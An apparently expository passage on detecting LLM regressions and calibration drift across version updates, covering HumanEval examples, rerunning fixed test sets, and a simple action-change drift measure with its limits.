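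A model update can change which problems a model solves as well as how many. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for problems that an old version solved and its successor got wrong. On HumanEval, the old versions of five open models each solved between 43 and 125 usable problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those. One of these problems asks how many collisions occur when n cars drive toward n others. Qwen2.5 returned the correct n², while Qwen3 returned n(n − 1)/2. Each version answered once, so an unlucky change of wording may explain some of the failures. But if a forecast ranks the problems in the wrong order after an update, refitting a curve can't correct it. No single warning sign predicted the new failures across all tasks and updates.

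*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on questions designed to mislead, a longer reasoning budget raised small models' confidence more than their accuracy, though the paper describes its evidence as uneven across model sizes. If that holds, a calibration curve fitted at a low reasoning setting would overestimate the chance of success at a high one.

The practical remedy is to test again after each change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for business researchers who use models to label text, recommends keeping a fixed set of items and rerunning it whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or sampling settings change. *RADE* (2026) adds a fresh set of unfamiliar requests to the fixed one, and a simple measure of drift, the share of requests for which the new version takes a different type of action from the old:

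D = P(old action ≠ new action)

For a system that chooses strategies, the action would be "use code" or "use words". A high D identifies problems worth inspecting, but a D of zero does not rule out failures, because D does not change if an update makes code fail where it used to work and the system keeps choosing code.

Checking the comparison between strategies means running both again. If exactly one strategy succeeds on about a quarter of problems, as in Stein and colleagues' evaluation, finding 100 such cases takes about 400 problems and 800 attempts. Even then, the share of those cases that only code solves has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a small drift would go unnoticed. A team that updates its model every few weeks might reasonably refit only the constant for each strategy, which takes far fewer results than refitting the whole curve, and accept an outdated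 slope.
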